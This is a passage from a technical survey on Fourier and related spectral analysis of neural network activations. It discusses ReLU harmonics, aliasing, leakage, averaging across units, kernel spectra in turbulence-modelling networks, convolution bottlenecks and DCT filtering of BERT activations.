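| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.3% | sixth harmonic, folded from 18 |
| 3 | 64 | 16.00 | 82.6% | the input wave |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.9% | fourth harmonic, folded from 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.12 | 16.1% | second harmonic |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1% | eighth harmonic, folded from 24 |

Frequencies 1, 5 and 7 have no power. (The shares include the mirror-image coefficients.) A linear plot shows the input's peak at 3 and a second peak at 6. A logarithmic plot, which most papers use, also shows a clear peak at 4, which has no obvious connection with 3. The input had no component at 4 or 6, and the unit produced both peaks only by clipping.

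Denser sampling exposes the folded peak where the axis allows it. With 32 samples over the same span, the fourth harmonic appears at its true frequency, 12, and the height of the wave at frequency 4 drops from 0.052 to 0.007. The peaks at 3 and 6 stay where they were. An axis of integers or tokens has no points between the samples, so this check is impossible. The peak at 4 then correctly describes the sequence, but it would be a mistake to infer a separate source for it.

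Watanabe and Wolf (2020), in *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU*, ran the same experiment with 100 samples. A sine of frequency 4 produced a constant, a weaker peak at 4, and new peaks at 8, 16 and 24. For a sine of frequency 40, the second harmonic at 80 exceeded the limit of 50 and folded. They conclude that the input frequency must stay below a quarter of the sampling rate. This condition prevents folding only for the second harmonic. The wave in the worked example meets it, at 3/16 of the sampling rate, but its fourth harmonic still folds. Preventing folding for every harmonic up to $h$ requires more than $2h$ samples per cycle of the input.

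The pattern of even harmonics also depends on the input being centred on zero. As Watanabe and Wolf point out, ReLU doesn't change a signal that is already positive, so a unit with a large enough bias adds no harmonics. A smaller positive bias produces odd harmonics. For example, adding 0.5 to the cosine before ReLU produces a third harmonic of height 0.07, half that of the second.

Other activation functions produce other patterns. Tanh turns a centred cosine into odd harmonics only, because negating its input negates its output. *Full-Precision and Ternarised Neural Networks with Tunnel-Diode Activation Functions* (2025) reports even harmonics for ReLU, at 32, 64 and 96 Hz, but strong peaks at both odd and even harmonics for an activation function modelled on a tunnel diode. Trained weights need not follow the same pattern as the activations. In networks trained on modular addition, *On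 the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found small weight components at three and five times each neuron's main frequency with ReLU, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found the third harmonic stronger, relative to the main frequency, with ReLU than with the other activation functions it tested.

### Mixtures of waves and deeper layers

Real units rarely receive a single wave. In *DC is all you need*, Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) work out what ReLU does to a mixture of waves. They write ReLU as $\frac{1}{2}(x + |x|)$ and replace $|x|$ with $\sqrt{x^2}$. Squaring a sum of cosines with frequencies $f_i$ gives waves at $2f_i$, at the sums $f_i + f_j$ and at the differences $f_i - f_j$. They then expand the square root as a power series, which produces combinations of those frequencies. A unit that receives waves with 5 and 6 cycles therefore also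 outputs a wave with 1 cycle, so slow variation after a ReLU doesn't prove that there was slow variation in its input.

They also argue that the series converges exponentially, so that a single ReLU widens the spectrum only a little, but this seems too optimistic. Their expansion requires a certain quantity to stay strictly between −1 and 1, and that quantity reaches −1 wherever $x$ crosses zero, which is where ReLU has its kink. The terms of the exact series above fall off only as $1/h^2$, the same slow decay that kinks cause in the spectrum of a ReLU network's output. Their simulation avoided folding because they sampled at 1,024 Hz and the input's highest frequency was 20 Hz.

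Applying a second ReLU directly after the first changes nothing, because the first leaves no negative values to clip. New frequencies keep appearing with depth because the linear layers between ReLUs produce negative values again. Kechris and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial networks. In the first, every convolution takes differences between neighbours, and the spectrum fills up until it covers the whole available range. In the second, every convolution is a moving average, and the high frequencies disappear again after each ReLU. They then examined a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the skin. Its input has two components, one at the heart rate and one at twice the heart rate. By the third convolutional layer, the activations had a strong constant component and peaks at higher multiples of the heart rate. An average-pooling layer then replaced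 neighbouring values with their mean, and in the sixth convolutional layer the high multiples were gone but the constant component remained.

Mehmeti-Göpel calls the upward drift "blueshift", following the 2021 paper *Ringing ReLUs*, which his thesis includes. *Ringing ReLUs* reports that the drift grows with depth and that residual connections dampen it. His explanation applies equally to trained and untrained networks, with any activation function that a polynomial can approximate. Raising a signal to the power $j$ convolves its spectrum with itself, and each convolution can raise the highest frequency.

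### Mean and trend

ReLU adds a constant, which appears at frequency 0 and is often the largest coefficient. In the worked example its power is 25.3, compared with 16 at the input wave's frequency. Analysts usually subtract each unit's mean, which sets the coefficient at frequency 0 to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A copy of the mean is worth keeping, though, because it can contain information about frequency. Kechris and colleagues show that after a wave passes through a convolution and then ReLU, its mean is $b/\pi$, where $b$ is the wave's amplitude after the convolution. Since a convolution amplifies some frequencies more than others, the mean depends on the input's frequency. In their test, an untrained convolution with a random two-sample kernel, followed by ReLU and an average over time, produced averages different enough to separate waves of about 3, 5 and 10 Hz. Removing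 the zero frequency from the spectrum would discard the averages that this network uses to distinguish the waves.

A trend distorts a spectrum more than a mean does. If a unit's activation rises in a straight line from 0 to 15 in steps of 1, it doesn't oscillate, yet after the mean is subtracted, 62% of the power is at frequency 1 and 16% at frequency 2, with the rest declining toward the highest frequency. This happens because the discrete Fourier transform treats the sequence as one cycle of an endless repetition, which includes a jump from 15 back to 0. An analyst who didn't plot the raw activations could easily mistake the trend for a slow wave. Such trends are common because a unit may respond more strongly to larger numbers, brighter images or later positions in a text.

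Fitting a straight line to each unit's activations and subtracting it removes the problem, but can also remove low-frequency power. A line partly matches a sine wave that completes exactly one cycle over the sample, so the subtraction removes about 60% of that wave's power, while a one-cycle cosine loses none. Claims about the lowest one or two frequencies therefore depend on the detrending, and it is best to show the spectrum with and without it, or to sample a longer span.

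### Leakage and the choice of basis

The transform has a similar difficulty with any wave that doesn't complete a whole number of cycles. Compare a cosine with 3 cycles over 16 samples and one with 2.5. The first has a power of 64 at frequency 3 and none at the others. The second has these powers at frequencies 0 to 8:

$$1.0,\quad 2.1,\quad 22.8,\quad 29.6,\quad 4.2,\quad 2.0,\quad 1.3,\quad 1.1,\quad 1.0.$$

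The single wave now appears as two large adjacent values, with smaller values across the rest of the spectrum. This is called leakage, and the smaller values can hide a weak but real peak elsewhere.

If the analyst suspects a particular period, the cleanest remedy is to make the number of samples a multiple of it. The integers from 0 to 999 contain exactly 100 cycles of period 10, but about 142.86 cycles of period 7. An analyst looking for period 7 can instead use the first 994 integers, which contain exactly 142 cycles.

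If the period is unknown, the analyst can multiply the activations by a window that fades to zero at both ends. The Hann window uses the weights $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \cos(2\pi n/N))$. For the wave with 2.5 cycles, it cuts the share of power at frequencies 5 and above from nearly 8% to under 0.1%. But it also blurs waves that complete a whole number of cycles, giving each frequency next to the peak a quarter of the peak's power. The analyst has to subtract the mean before applying the window, or the window will spread it into frequency 1.

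The discrete cosine transform treats a sequence as if it continued with its mirror image instead of jumping back to the start. For the ramp from 0 to 15, this puts 98.6% of the variation on a single cosine, the one that completes half a cycle. The transform is therefore a sensible choice for separating slow from fast variation in a sequence with unrelated ends, such as the neuron activations over a document that Tamkin and colleagues studied. It is worse at finding exact periods because it uses only cosines, and a sine with the same period as one of them spreads over several. Watanabe and Wolf note that it also takes less computation than the Fourier transform. The Hartley transform, which adds the sine and cosine sums together, gives real coefficients, as the cosine transform does.

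None of these transforms shows where along the axis a frequency occurs. To find out, the analyst can cut the axis into short windows and transform each one, or use wavelets, which are brief wave packets of different widths placed at different positions. Both methods lose some precision in frequency to gain precision in position. *Adaptive Local Frequency Filtering for Fourier-Encoded Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) applied the same Hann window to equal-sized image patches from a smooth area, an edge and a texture, and found clearly different spectra. A transform of the whole image would have mixed them. Fourier is the natural basis for a question about a fixed period, such as the last digit of a number, but a wavelet or windowed transform will usually be easier to interpret for a unit that responds to edges.

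### Combining units

A layer may have hundreds of units, but the analyst usually wants a single spectrum for the whole layer. The two obvious ways to compute it can give opposite results.

Two units can receive the same wave with opposite signs, $\cos\theta$ and $-\cos\theta$, with three cycles over 16 samples as before. Before ReLU, their average is zero everywhere, although each has a power of 64 at frequency 3. After ReLU, their average is $\frac{1}{2}|\cos\theta|$. The waves at frequency 3 still cancel, but the even harmonics remain because they are the same in both units. The spectrum of the average has 93% of its variation at frequency 6 and none at 3, the only frequency that either unit received. Transforming each unit first and then averaging the powers gives the spectrum in the table, with the main peak at 3.

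So the default should be to transform each unit's activations first and then average the power across units. With many units of equal strength and random phases, averaging activations first reduces the power at their common frequency by a factor equal to the number of units, on average. The one good use for the average activation is to measure how well the units' phases align. The power of the average divided by the average power is 1 when all units are in phase at that frequency and near 0 when they cancel.

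Averaging raw power across units lets a few strongly varying units determine the curve. Scaling each unit to the same total power first weights all units equally, including those that hardly vary and consist mostly of rounding error. Units below some minimum variance can be left out to avoid this. The analyst should say which average the plot shows, since the raw average shows the frequencies where the layer varies most, while the scaled average shows what a typical unit does.

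In two dimensions, each coefficient has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Radial averaging reduces the grid of powers to a curve by taking the mean over each ring of coefficients at about the same distance from zero frequency. This suits patterns without a preferred direction. But at radius 40 the ring contains about 250 coefficients, and a set of parallel stripes occupies only two of them, so averaging lowers the stripes' peak by a factor of about 125. It also makes horizontal and vertical stripes indistinguishable. Summing the powers in each ring keeps the stripes' full power, but makes the power of featureless noise appear to rise with frequency, because the outer rings have more coefficients.

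On a rectangular grid, the rings should be based on cycles per pixel rather than the index, because the same index can mean a different frequency along each axis. In an image 768 pixels wide and 512 high, index 48 means one cycle per 16 pixels horizontally but one per 10.7 pixels vertically.

### Normalising and choosing a baseline

To compare layers of different sizes, analysts usually plot each frequency's share of the variation instead of its raw power. Because the shares add up to one, a layer's high-frequency share rises when its low-frequency power falls, even if its high-frequency power hasn't changed. Absolute power on a common scale is safer for measuring growth or loss at a given frequency. *Adaptive Local Frequency Filtering* takes this approach, measuring all its patches against the same reference power.

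The last step is to check whether each peak rises above the background spectrum. Most natural signals have more power at low frequencies, so a fixed threshold would always pick out the low end. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (Csaky, 2023) shows a typical spectrum of the brain's magnetic field, in which power falls roughly as one over frequency. Two peaks rise above this slope, one around 10 Hz and a sharp one at 60 Hz caused by the mains supply. Comparing each frequency with its neighbours, as in the definition of a Fourier spike, finds both peaks, but recognising the 60 Hz peak as interference requires knowledge of the apparatus.

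For hidden layers, the choice of baseline depends on which innocent explanation the analyst wants to exclude.

- Shuffling the order of the samples shows how large a peak chance can produce. It is larger than most people expect. In pure noise with 500 frequencies, the largest power is on average nearly seven times the mean. Averaging over many units shrinks these fluctuations, though by less than the number of units suggests, because units in a layer tend to vary together.
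- The same network with its initial random weights shows what the architecture does by itself. The extra peaks at 4 and 6 in the worked example come from clipping alone, so an untrained unit with the same input would show them too.
- The spectrum of the input along the same axis shows what the layer has merely passed on.

A peak that remains after all three comparisons is a property of the trained layer. Probes are needed to test whether information can be decoded from it, and ablations are needed to test whether the network uses it.

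### Coordinate networks

A coordinate network, also known as an implicit neural representation, takes a position as input and returns the value of a signal there. When trained on a single photograph, it maps a pixel's two coordinates to a colour and so stores a copy of the picture. In these networks, frequency across inputs and frequency within an input are the same, because each input is one position and moving between pixels changes the input. Evaluating a hidden unit at every position therefore produces an image whose spectrum describes both kinds of frequency. Spectral bias is visible in the network's output, because a network that is slow to fit high frequencies produces a blurred image.

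Designers counter the blur with activation functions that oscillate. Shor, Litany and Bronstein (2026), in *Learnable Spectral Activations*, compare three of them. Write $u$ for the weighted sum that enters a unit:

$$\text{SIREN: } \sin(\omega_0 u), \qquad \text{FINER: } \sin\!\big(\omega_0(|u|+1)u\big), \qquad \text{LSA: } u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \sin(2\pi k u).$$

SIREN applies a sine to each weighted sum. FINER also uses a sine, but it oscillates faster as $u$ moves away from zero, and at $|u| = 1$ it oscillates three times as fast as at 0. The third function, the paper's proposed learned spectral activation, starts close to the identity. Training then determines how much of each harmonic to add, through coefficients $a_k$ that all units in a layer share. ReLU, by contrast, adds harmonics to a centred wave in fixed proportions.

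Shor and colleagues fitted separate networks to 24 photographs of 768 by 512 pixels. Each network had four nonlinear layers of 256 units, with $\omega_0 = 30$ for SIREN and FINER and $K = 32$ for LSA. Reconstruction quality averaged 38.1 decibels for LSA, 37.3 for FINER and 35.0 for SIREN. An increase of 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold reduction in squared error.

To see how the layers differed, Shor and colleagues evaluated the trained networks on a dense grid of positions. For each layer, they mapped the root-mean-square activation over all units, which shows where in the image the layer is active. They then computed the radial spectra of the two units with the largest variance over the image. In SIREN and FINER, early units oscillated across the whole image, later ones followed its contents, and the spectra changed markedly from layer to layer. LSA's units were less regular and more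 localised from the early layers on, and their spectra stayed similar throughout. Shor and colleagues take this as a sign that LSA produces part of the required complexity inside individual units, while the other two build it up over several layers.

They caution that these spectra describe only the dominant components, not the full representation, because they come only from the selected units. Two units out of 256 are less than 1% of a layer. Choosing the units with the largest variance also means choosing those with the most power, by Parseval's theorem, and in most signals that favours slow variation.

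Part of the contrast also follows from the formulas. In SIREN's first layer, $u$ is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, so every unit produces parallel stripes even before training. With coordinates from −1 to 1, a horizontal weight of 0.5 gives $30 \times 0.5/\pi \approx 4.8$ cycles across the image. An LSA unit in the same layer is a ramp plus waves, and the unsubtracted ramp adds a smooth slope of low-frequency power. The later layers are more informative because their output depends more on the weights. A stronger comparison would subtract a fitted plane from each of the 256 units, average their power, and show the untrained networks alongside.

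Shor and colleagues also plot the learned coefficients $a_k$. Early layers tend to suppress or strengthen particular harmonics, while later layers keep a broader range. These plots look like layer spectra but have a different axis, since $k$ counts cycles per unit of $u$, not cycles across the image. In a unit with large weights, $u$ changes a lot within a few pixels, so the same coefficient can produce coarse stripes in one unit and fine stripes in another.

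Coordinate networks accept any position, so an analyst can also sample them between the training points to detect frequencies that the training grid can't distinguish. On 16 evenly spaced points, for example, waves with 4 and 12 cycles are identical, but halfway between the points they have opposite signs. Shor and colleagues used such midpoints to test networks trained on 16,000 samples of an audio signal. Some of the networks received the time coordinate together with sines and cosines of it at random frequencies, a common way of making high frequencies easier to fit. With higher input frequencies, SIREN matched the training points better but became much worse between them, while LSA remained stable. A spectrum of the hidden layers therefore requires a grid at least twice as fine as the training grid, because on the training grid the fast waves that distort the sound between samples would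 appear as harmless slow ones.

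## Analysing feature maps and token sequences

Pixels and tokens come in a natural order, so an analyst can measure frequency across their positions within an input. For convolutional layers, the analyst can also trace a change in the activations back to particular weights, because the equations for each layer relate its output spectrum to its input spectrum.

### The spectrum of a convolutional layer

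Take one row of $N$ grid points whose ends join up, as in a simulation of fluid in a periodic box. A kernel with weights $w_m$ turns the previous layer's activations $g_n$ into

$$h_n = \sum_m w_m\, g_{n-m}.$$

To get the spectrum of $h$, multiply by $e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$ and sum over $n$. The exponential splits into a factor that depends on $m$ and a factor that depends on $p = n-m$, and the double sum becomes a product:

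$$H_k = \Big(\sum_m w_m\, e^{-2\pi i km/N}\Big)\Big(\sum_p g_p\, e^{-2\pi i kp/N}\Big) = W_k\, G_k.$$

This is the convolution theorem. $W_k$ is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel after padding it with zeros to length $N$. Its size is the factor by which the kernel amplifies or weakens a wave with $k$ cycles, and its angle is the shift in the wave's phase. (Machine learning libraries usually compute the sum with $g_{n+m}$, which flips the kernel but leaves $|W_k|$ unchanged.)

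For example, a kernel that averages five neighbouring points has

$$W_k = \tfrac{1}{5}(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta), \qquad \theta = 2\pi k/N.$$

On a grid of 128 points, the five-weight kernel keeps 99.8% of the amplitude of a wave with one cycle, 77.5% at 10 cycles and 27% at 20 cycles, and it removes waves with about 26 cycles almost entirely. It is therefore a low-pass filter with a gradual cutoff. With five weights, $W_k$ can change only gradually with $k$, so no kernel of this width can keep all waves below 10 cycles and remove all those above, and a sharper cutoff takes several layers.

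In two dimensions, $k$ becomes a pair of frequencies, $\mathbf{k} = (k_x, k_y)$. A layer also has many channels. Writing hats for Fourier transforms, the value of output channel $j$ before the activation function has the spectrum

$$\hat h_j(\mathbf{k}) = \sum_\beta \hat W_{\beta j}(\mathbf{k})\, \hat g_\beta(\mathbf{k}) + \hat b_j(\mathbf{k}),$$

where $\beta$ runs over the input channels. The bias $b_j$ is the same at every grid point and contributes only at zero frequency. The terms of the sum are complex numbers, so two channels with equal power can reinforce each other or cancel, depending on their phases. The power spectra of the input channels and the kernels are therefore not enough to predict the power spectrum of the output.

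ReLU comes next. It multiplies $h_j$ by a mask $M_j$ that is 1 where $h_j$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Just as convolution in space is multiplication in frequency, multiplication in space is convolution in frequency. On an $N \times N$ grid,

$$\hat g_j(\mathbf{k}) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{\mathbf{q}} \hat M_j(\mathbf{q})\, \hat h_j(\mathbf{k}-\mathbf{q}).$$

Each frequency $\mathbf{q}$ in the mask moves part of the wave at $\mathbf{k}-\mathbf{q}$ to $\mathbf{k}$, which is how ReLU creates harmonics. Unless $h_j$ has the same sign everywhere, the mask has sharp edges, and so it has some power at nearly every frequency. In their 2022 preprint, Subel and colleagues write $\hat M_j$ as a sum of exponentials, one for each grid point where $h_j$ is positive. The formula is limited because an analyst has to run the network to find those points.

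The derivation is exact only when the feature map's edges wrap around. Networks for photographs usually pad the border with zeros instead, which makes the product rule approximate. Layers that shrink the feature map also fold high frequencies onto low ones.

### Retraining a turbulence model

A simulation of turbulence on a coarse grid misses the small eddies, so it needs an extra term for their effect on the resolved flow. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling* (2023), the journal version of their preprint, Subel, Guan and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict this term at every point of a 128-by-128 grid. The inputs are the vorticity, which measures local rotation, and the stream function, a smoother field whose contour lines the flow follows. The network has 11 convolutional layers, of which layers 2 to 10 are hidden. Each hidden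 layer has 64 channels and therefore 64 × 64 = 4,096 kernels of 5 by 5 weights.

A network trained on one flow usually does badly on another. Transfer learning corrects this by retraining a few layers on a small amount of data from the new flow while keeping the others frozen. Subel and colleagues trained each original network on 2,000 snapshots and retrained it on 200. For each of three pairs of flows, they tried retraining all 129 combinations of one, two or three hidden layers.

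| Pair | Original flow | New flow | Main change in the missing term | Best layers to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying to forced | No forcing, Reynolds number 32,000 | Steady forcing, Reynolds number 10,000 | Large and small scales | 2 and 5 | 10 |
| Higher Reynolds number | Reynolds number 1,000 | Reynolds number 100,000 | Mostly small scales | 2 | 7 |
| Coarser forcing | Forcing at 25 cycles across the box | Forcing at 4 cycles | Large scales | 2 | 10 |

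(The Reynolds number compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity, and a higher one allows finer eddies.)

Layer 2 was the best single layer to retrain for all three pairs. The usual advice is to retrain the last layers, based on the reasoning that the early layers of an image classifier learn general features and the late ones learn features specific to the training images. For the decaying-to-forced pair, a simulation with layer 10 retrained was as poor as one with no retraining. The choice of layer mattered much less for the coarser-forcing pair, and even retraining layer 10 was good enough in a full simulation.

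Subel and colleagues then used spectra to explain the difference. They computed the spectrum of the last hidden layer, averaged over its channels, for the same inputs before and after retraining. Retraining layer 2 changed this spectrum at most frequencies, including the lowest. Retraining layer 10 hardly changed it for the decaying-to-forced pair, and left it almost unchanged below 10 cycles for the other two pairs. Since the missing term differs at large scales within each pair, they conclude that layer 10 can't make the necessary correction.

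To find the kernels responsible, they ranked those in a layer by how much their Fourier transforms had changed. (By Parseval's theorem, ranking them by the change in their 25 weights would give the same order.) Only a few of the 4,096 kernels had changed substantially. In layer 2, retraining had turned several nearly inactive kernels into clear low-pass filters. In layer 10, the most-changed kernels mostly became complicated filters without a clear type, though some were band-pass or high-pass. One new low-pass kernel in layer 2 altered a channel's activation spectrum only up to about 20 cycles, while a new high-pass kernel in layer 10 altered only the high frequencies.

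Comparing spectra before and after ReLU helped separate the effect of the weights from that of the mask. Changes to the weights had a large effect for all three pairs. The mask had a large effect only for the decaying-to-forced pair, where retraining layer 2 also produced more complex kernels that affected which grid points were positive. Kernel spectra are therefore a better guide to the other two pairs.

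Layer 2 is clearly the better layer to retrain for these flows, but the explanation based on scale is less certain. The spectrum of the last hidden layer is computed from the activation averaged across channels, so waves with opposite phases in different channels can cancel. The output layer instead applies a separate kernel to each channel and adds the results, so the spectrum of that weighted sum would be more relevant.

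The higher-Reynolds-number pair also fits the explanation poorly. In that pair, the missing term changes mostly at small scales, and Subel and colleagues say that the deeper layers can learn such changes too. But layer 2 was still the best choice, and the worst was layer 7 rather than layer 10. A simpler reading is that almost any correction, whatever its scale, works better in layer 2 because nine more layers can build on it.

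The kernels in layer 10 have 25 weights each, as in layer 2, so they can represent the same filters, including low-pass ones. If layer 10 fails to learn low-pass filters, the cause must be in the training or in the activations it receives from layer 9. An ablation would help to determine how much the new filters matter. It would restore the few most-changed kernels in layer 2 to their old weights and test whether the error in the missing term returns only at low frequencies.

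Subel and colleagues have evidence that layer 2 is easier to train. Before any retraining, they shifted the weights of selected layers in two random directions and computed the error on the new flow at each step. The resulting error surface was smooth and low for layer 2, and for layers 2 and 5 together, but much higher and less regular for the deep layers. During retraining, the error also fell fastest for layer 2. They recommend comparing the spectra of the two flows and computing these surfaces before choosing a layer, then using activation and kernel spectra to check what the retrained layer has learned. Computing the surfaces requires no retraining, so it can replace much of the trial and error in choosing a layer.

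### Kernels as filters in ocean turbulence

A layer with 4,096 kernels has too many to inspect one by one, so Subel and colleagues used k-means clustering to group the kernels' Fourier transforms by similarity, then looked at the average of each group. In the preprint, they describe the results as low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters. In the journal version, they add Gabor filters, which are waves under a bell-shaped envelope and respond to stripes of a particular width and direction.

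The ocean study by Darman and colleagues gives a good reason not to read such a list as a description of the physics that the network has learned. They simulated two connected layers of ocean in four configurations, two that produced round eddies of different sizes and two that produced jets running east and west. A network with nine convolutional layers and 64-by-64 feature maps predicted the missing term in each. The groups of kernels in layer 2 were low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters in all four cases. Darman and colleagues conclude that the types of kernel do not by themselves distinguish one physical system from another.

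Some of this follows from the size of the kernels. In one dimension, a kernel with two weights $a$ and $b$ multiplies the power at angle $\theta$ by

$$|W(\theta)|^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta.$$

The magnitude response of a two-weight kernel $(a, b)$ is largest at zero frequency if the weights have the same sign and at the highest frequency if they have opposite signs. Every such kernel is therefore low-pass or high-pass, even if its weights are random. A third weight makes band-pass kernels possible, such as $(-1, 0, 1)$. Five-by-five kernels allow more variety, but their spectra are still smooth surfaces with few bumps, so any large collection of them will include low-pass, high-pass and band-pass kernels. Clustering the kernels of an untrained network would show which types appear without training.

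Darman and colleagues found the frequency at which each kernel in layer 2 responds most strongly, before and after retraining for a new configuration. Peaks that stayed at the same frequency grew taller on average, and those that moved often shifted to a lower frequency. The method assumes that each kernel has a single main peak, which they acknowledge is not always true. Their measure of movement also ignores direction, which is a limitation for jets because they vary far more from north to south than from east to west.

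They also followed the activation spectra through the network. When they applied a network trained on the smaller eddies to another configuration, its activations had too little power from the early layers onwards, and so did its output. Retraining layer 2 raised that layer's spectrum, sometimes only slightly, but the difference carried through the later layers and brought the output close to the correct spectrum. The activation results are hard to interpret because the baseline is the same network's activations on its original flow, and a different flow can produce different activations even in a network that handles it perfectly. The output results don't have this problem, because they compare the output with the true missing term.

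Spectral error also revealed a failure that correlation, a standard score, did not. In the upper ocean layer, the spectrum of the transferred network's predictions was clearly wrong, yet they correlated with the true terms about as well as the predictions of a network trained on the new configuration. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a prediction that is half the correct size everywhere still scores 1, while its spectrum shows the lost amplitude.

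Darman and colleagues retrained only layer 2 in the ocean study, so the study doesn't test the advice to choose that layer. It does show that retraining layer 2 works on another kind of flow, with 2% or 10% of the original amount of data.

### Do these results show spectral bias?

Subel and colleagues found that retraining layer 2 converged faster than retraining layer 10. Citing spectral bias, they suggest that layer 2 was learning the large scales and layer 10 the small ones.

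This step needs more support because spectral bias concerns frequency across inputs, whereas the scales of a flow are frequencies within a single input. Spectral bias also describes the order in which a network fits different parts of a target, which does not directly indicate which of two layers will train faster. A layer can converge quickly for other reasons, such as the smoother error surface that Subel and colleagues found for layer 2.

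The two kinds of frequency do coincide along one path through the inputs, which is traced by sliding the flow sideways. The output of a convolutional network with wrap-around edges slides with the flow, so the output at a fixed point varies at the spatial frequency of the output map. But when a finely detailed flow slides, the input values also change quickly. As with the copied stripes, fast variation along this path doesn't necessarily make the target hard to fit.

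Justifying the appeal would require showing that the large-scale part of the missing term is a smoother function of the flow than the small-scale part. An analyst could test this by gradually blending one flow into another, computing the true missing term at each step, splitting it into large and small scales, and comparing the spectra of the two parts along the blend.

Large scales may come first for a different reason, which a simple case makes clear. Take a single linear convolution whose kernel is as wide as the grid, and suppose that some kernel $W^*$ would produce the target exactly. By the convolution theorem and Parseval's theorem, the squared error splits into separate terms for each frequency. Gradient descent in continuous time, with learning rate $\eta$, then gives

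$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_k - W^*_k\big) = -\eta\, \big\langle |G_k|^2 \big\rangle \big(W_k - W^*_k\big),$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the training inputs. The kernel's response at a spatial frequency is learned at a rate proportional to the input's power at that frequency. If the inputs have a hundred times more power at one cycle than at ten, the kernel learns the correct response at one cycle a hundred times faster.

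The turbulence data favour large scales in the same way. The vorticity is minus the sum of the stream function's second derivatives in the two directions, so the stream function's power at $k$ cycles is the vorticity's power divided by $k^4$, which is 10,000 at 10 cycles. The order in which the network learns the scales would then come from the data, as He and colleagues argued for photographs, and inputs made mostly of fine texture would reverse that order.

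This model ignores that kernels with 25 weights can't adjust each frequency separately, that ReLU mixes frequencies, and that layer 2 receives the output of layer 1 rather than the flow itself. The direct test is to retrain layers 2 and 10 separately and record the error in the missing term at each spatial frequency after every epoch. If the large-scale error falls first in both cases, the order in which the errors fall depends little on which layer the analyst retrains. Subel and colleagues say that no complete theory yet explains which layers learn which scales, and that their findings are probably specific to their flows and architecture.

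### Which frequencies survive in the middle layers

In *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, Wen and Jacot (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that deep convolutional networks trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights carry only a few spatial frequencies through their middle layers. The early layers convert the input to those frequencies, and the last layers convert them into the output. Wen and Jacot call the narrow part in between a convolution bottleneck.

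The argument rests on the cost of passing a wave through a layer unchanged. Suppose that every layer includes a fixed smoothing step, called pooling, which multiplies the wave at frequency $i$ by $\tilde m_i$. To undo the smoothing, the weights have to multiply the wave by $1/\tilde m_i$, which adds $1/\tilde m_i^2$ to the penalty. A very deep network pays this in nearly every layer, so the cheapest solution uses as few frequencies and channels as possible, and prefers frequencies that pooling hardly weakens. Wen and Jacot define the minimum cost per layer as

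$$\mathrm{Rank}_{CBN}(f) = \min_{f = h \circ g}\ \sum_c \sum_{i \in I_c} \frac{1}{\tilde m_i^2}.$$

Here $g$ maps the input to the middle representation, $h$ maps that to the output, and $I_c$ is the set of frequencies that channel $c$ uses.

For images 13 pixels wide and pooling over three pixels in each direction, the penalty per layer is 1.17 for a horizontal wave with one cycle, 1.97 for two cycles, and about 106 for four. It drops back to about 10 for six cycles, because averaging three pixels weakens waves with a period near three pixels the most. Without pooling, the penalty is 1 at every frequency, and the argument doesn't imply a preference for low frequencies.

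Wen and Jacot prove that the minimum penalty per layer of a very deep network can't exceed this rank, and they prove separate lower bounds. They conjecture that this penalty equals the rank, but can show it only in some cases. They also prove that networks close to the minimum penalty have the bottleneck in most of their weight matrices. The corresponding result for activations needs a further assumption about training with large learning rates, and they prove it only for networks without pooling. Whether gradient descent reaches such low-penalty solutions remains open.

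Their experiments show the effect clearly on small problems. One network learned to reproduce handwritten zeros on a 13-by-13 grid after passing them through 12 layers of 50 channels. Its middle layers kept eight components: three constants, four waves with a single cycle in one direction, and one with a single cycle in both. Strengthening or weakening one component at a time changed features of the zero such as its size, boldness or angle. A network that classified digits kept only six constants because its architecture averaged each channel over the whole image before the final classification, which discarded every other frequency.

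A third experiment shows that the bottleneck does more than low-pass filtering. Wen and Jacot multiplied smooth random shapes by a fine pattern with five cycles in each direction, and trained a network to reproduce the resulting images. The multiplication shifted the shapes' frequencies, so the images had power only around the pattern's frequency. In the middle layers, the network kept the pattern at its high frequency and stored the shapes separately at low frequencies. No linear layer can move a shape from high to low frequencies in this way, so the early layers must have used their nonlinearity.

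Phase carried the important information in a network that predicted the next four frames of a falling ball from the previous four. The middle layers used pairs of waves with one cycle across the image. The phases of the stronger pair gave the ball's position, and the phase difference between the stronger and weaker pairs gave its velocity. A power spectrum would show these waves but would look the same wherever the ball was.

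The theory doesn't carry over directly to the turbulence networks, which have no pooling and use 5-by-5 kernels. These kernels are too small to select a single frequency, as the image-sized kernels in Wen and Jacot's networks can. But one part of the method would still be useful. At each frequency, a layer's kernels form a matrix that maps input channels to output channels, and Wen and Jacot plot the singular values of these matrices after including the effect of pooling. Because each matrix contains all the channels, its singular values reflect how kernels reinforce or cancel one another, which an analyst would miss by looking at each of the 4,096 kernels separately.

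### Neurons over a text

Tamkin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform both to describe and to filter BERT's activations. They transformed each of the 768 activations across a sequence of 512 tokens and divided the coefficients into five bands, each named after a unit of language. To filter the activations, they kept one band, set the other coefficients to zero, and transformed back. This gave each token a vector containing only slow, medium or fast variation across the sequence.

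| Band | Example of scale | Coefficients | Number of coefficients | Period stated in the paper (tokens) | Period from $2N/k$ (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Word | 130–511 | 382 | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | Clause | 34–129 | 96 | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Mid | Sentence | 9–33 | 25 | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | Paragraph | 2–8 | 7 | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Low | Document | 0–1 | 2 | 256 and above | 1,024 and constant |

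Because the paper doubles the index, all its stated periods are about four times too short. The high band's lower limit of one token shows the error, since no sampled wave can have a period that short. The error doesn't affect the filters, because the indices define them, but the "sentence" band covers variation over 31 to 114 tokens, closer to a long sentence or a short paragraph.

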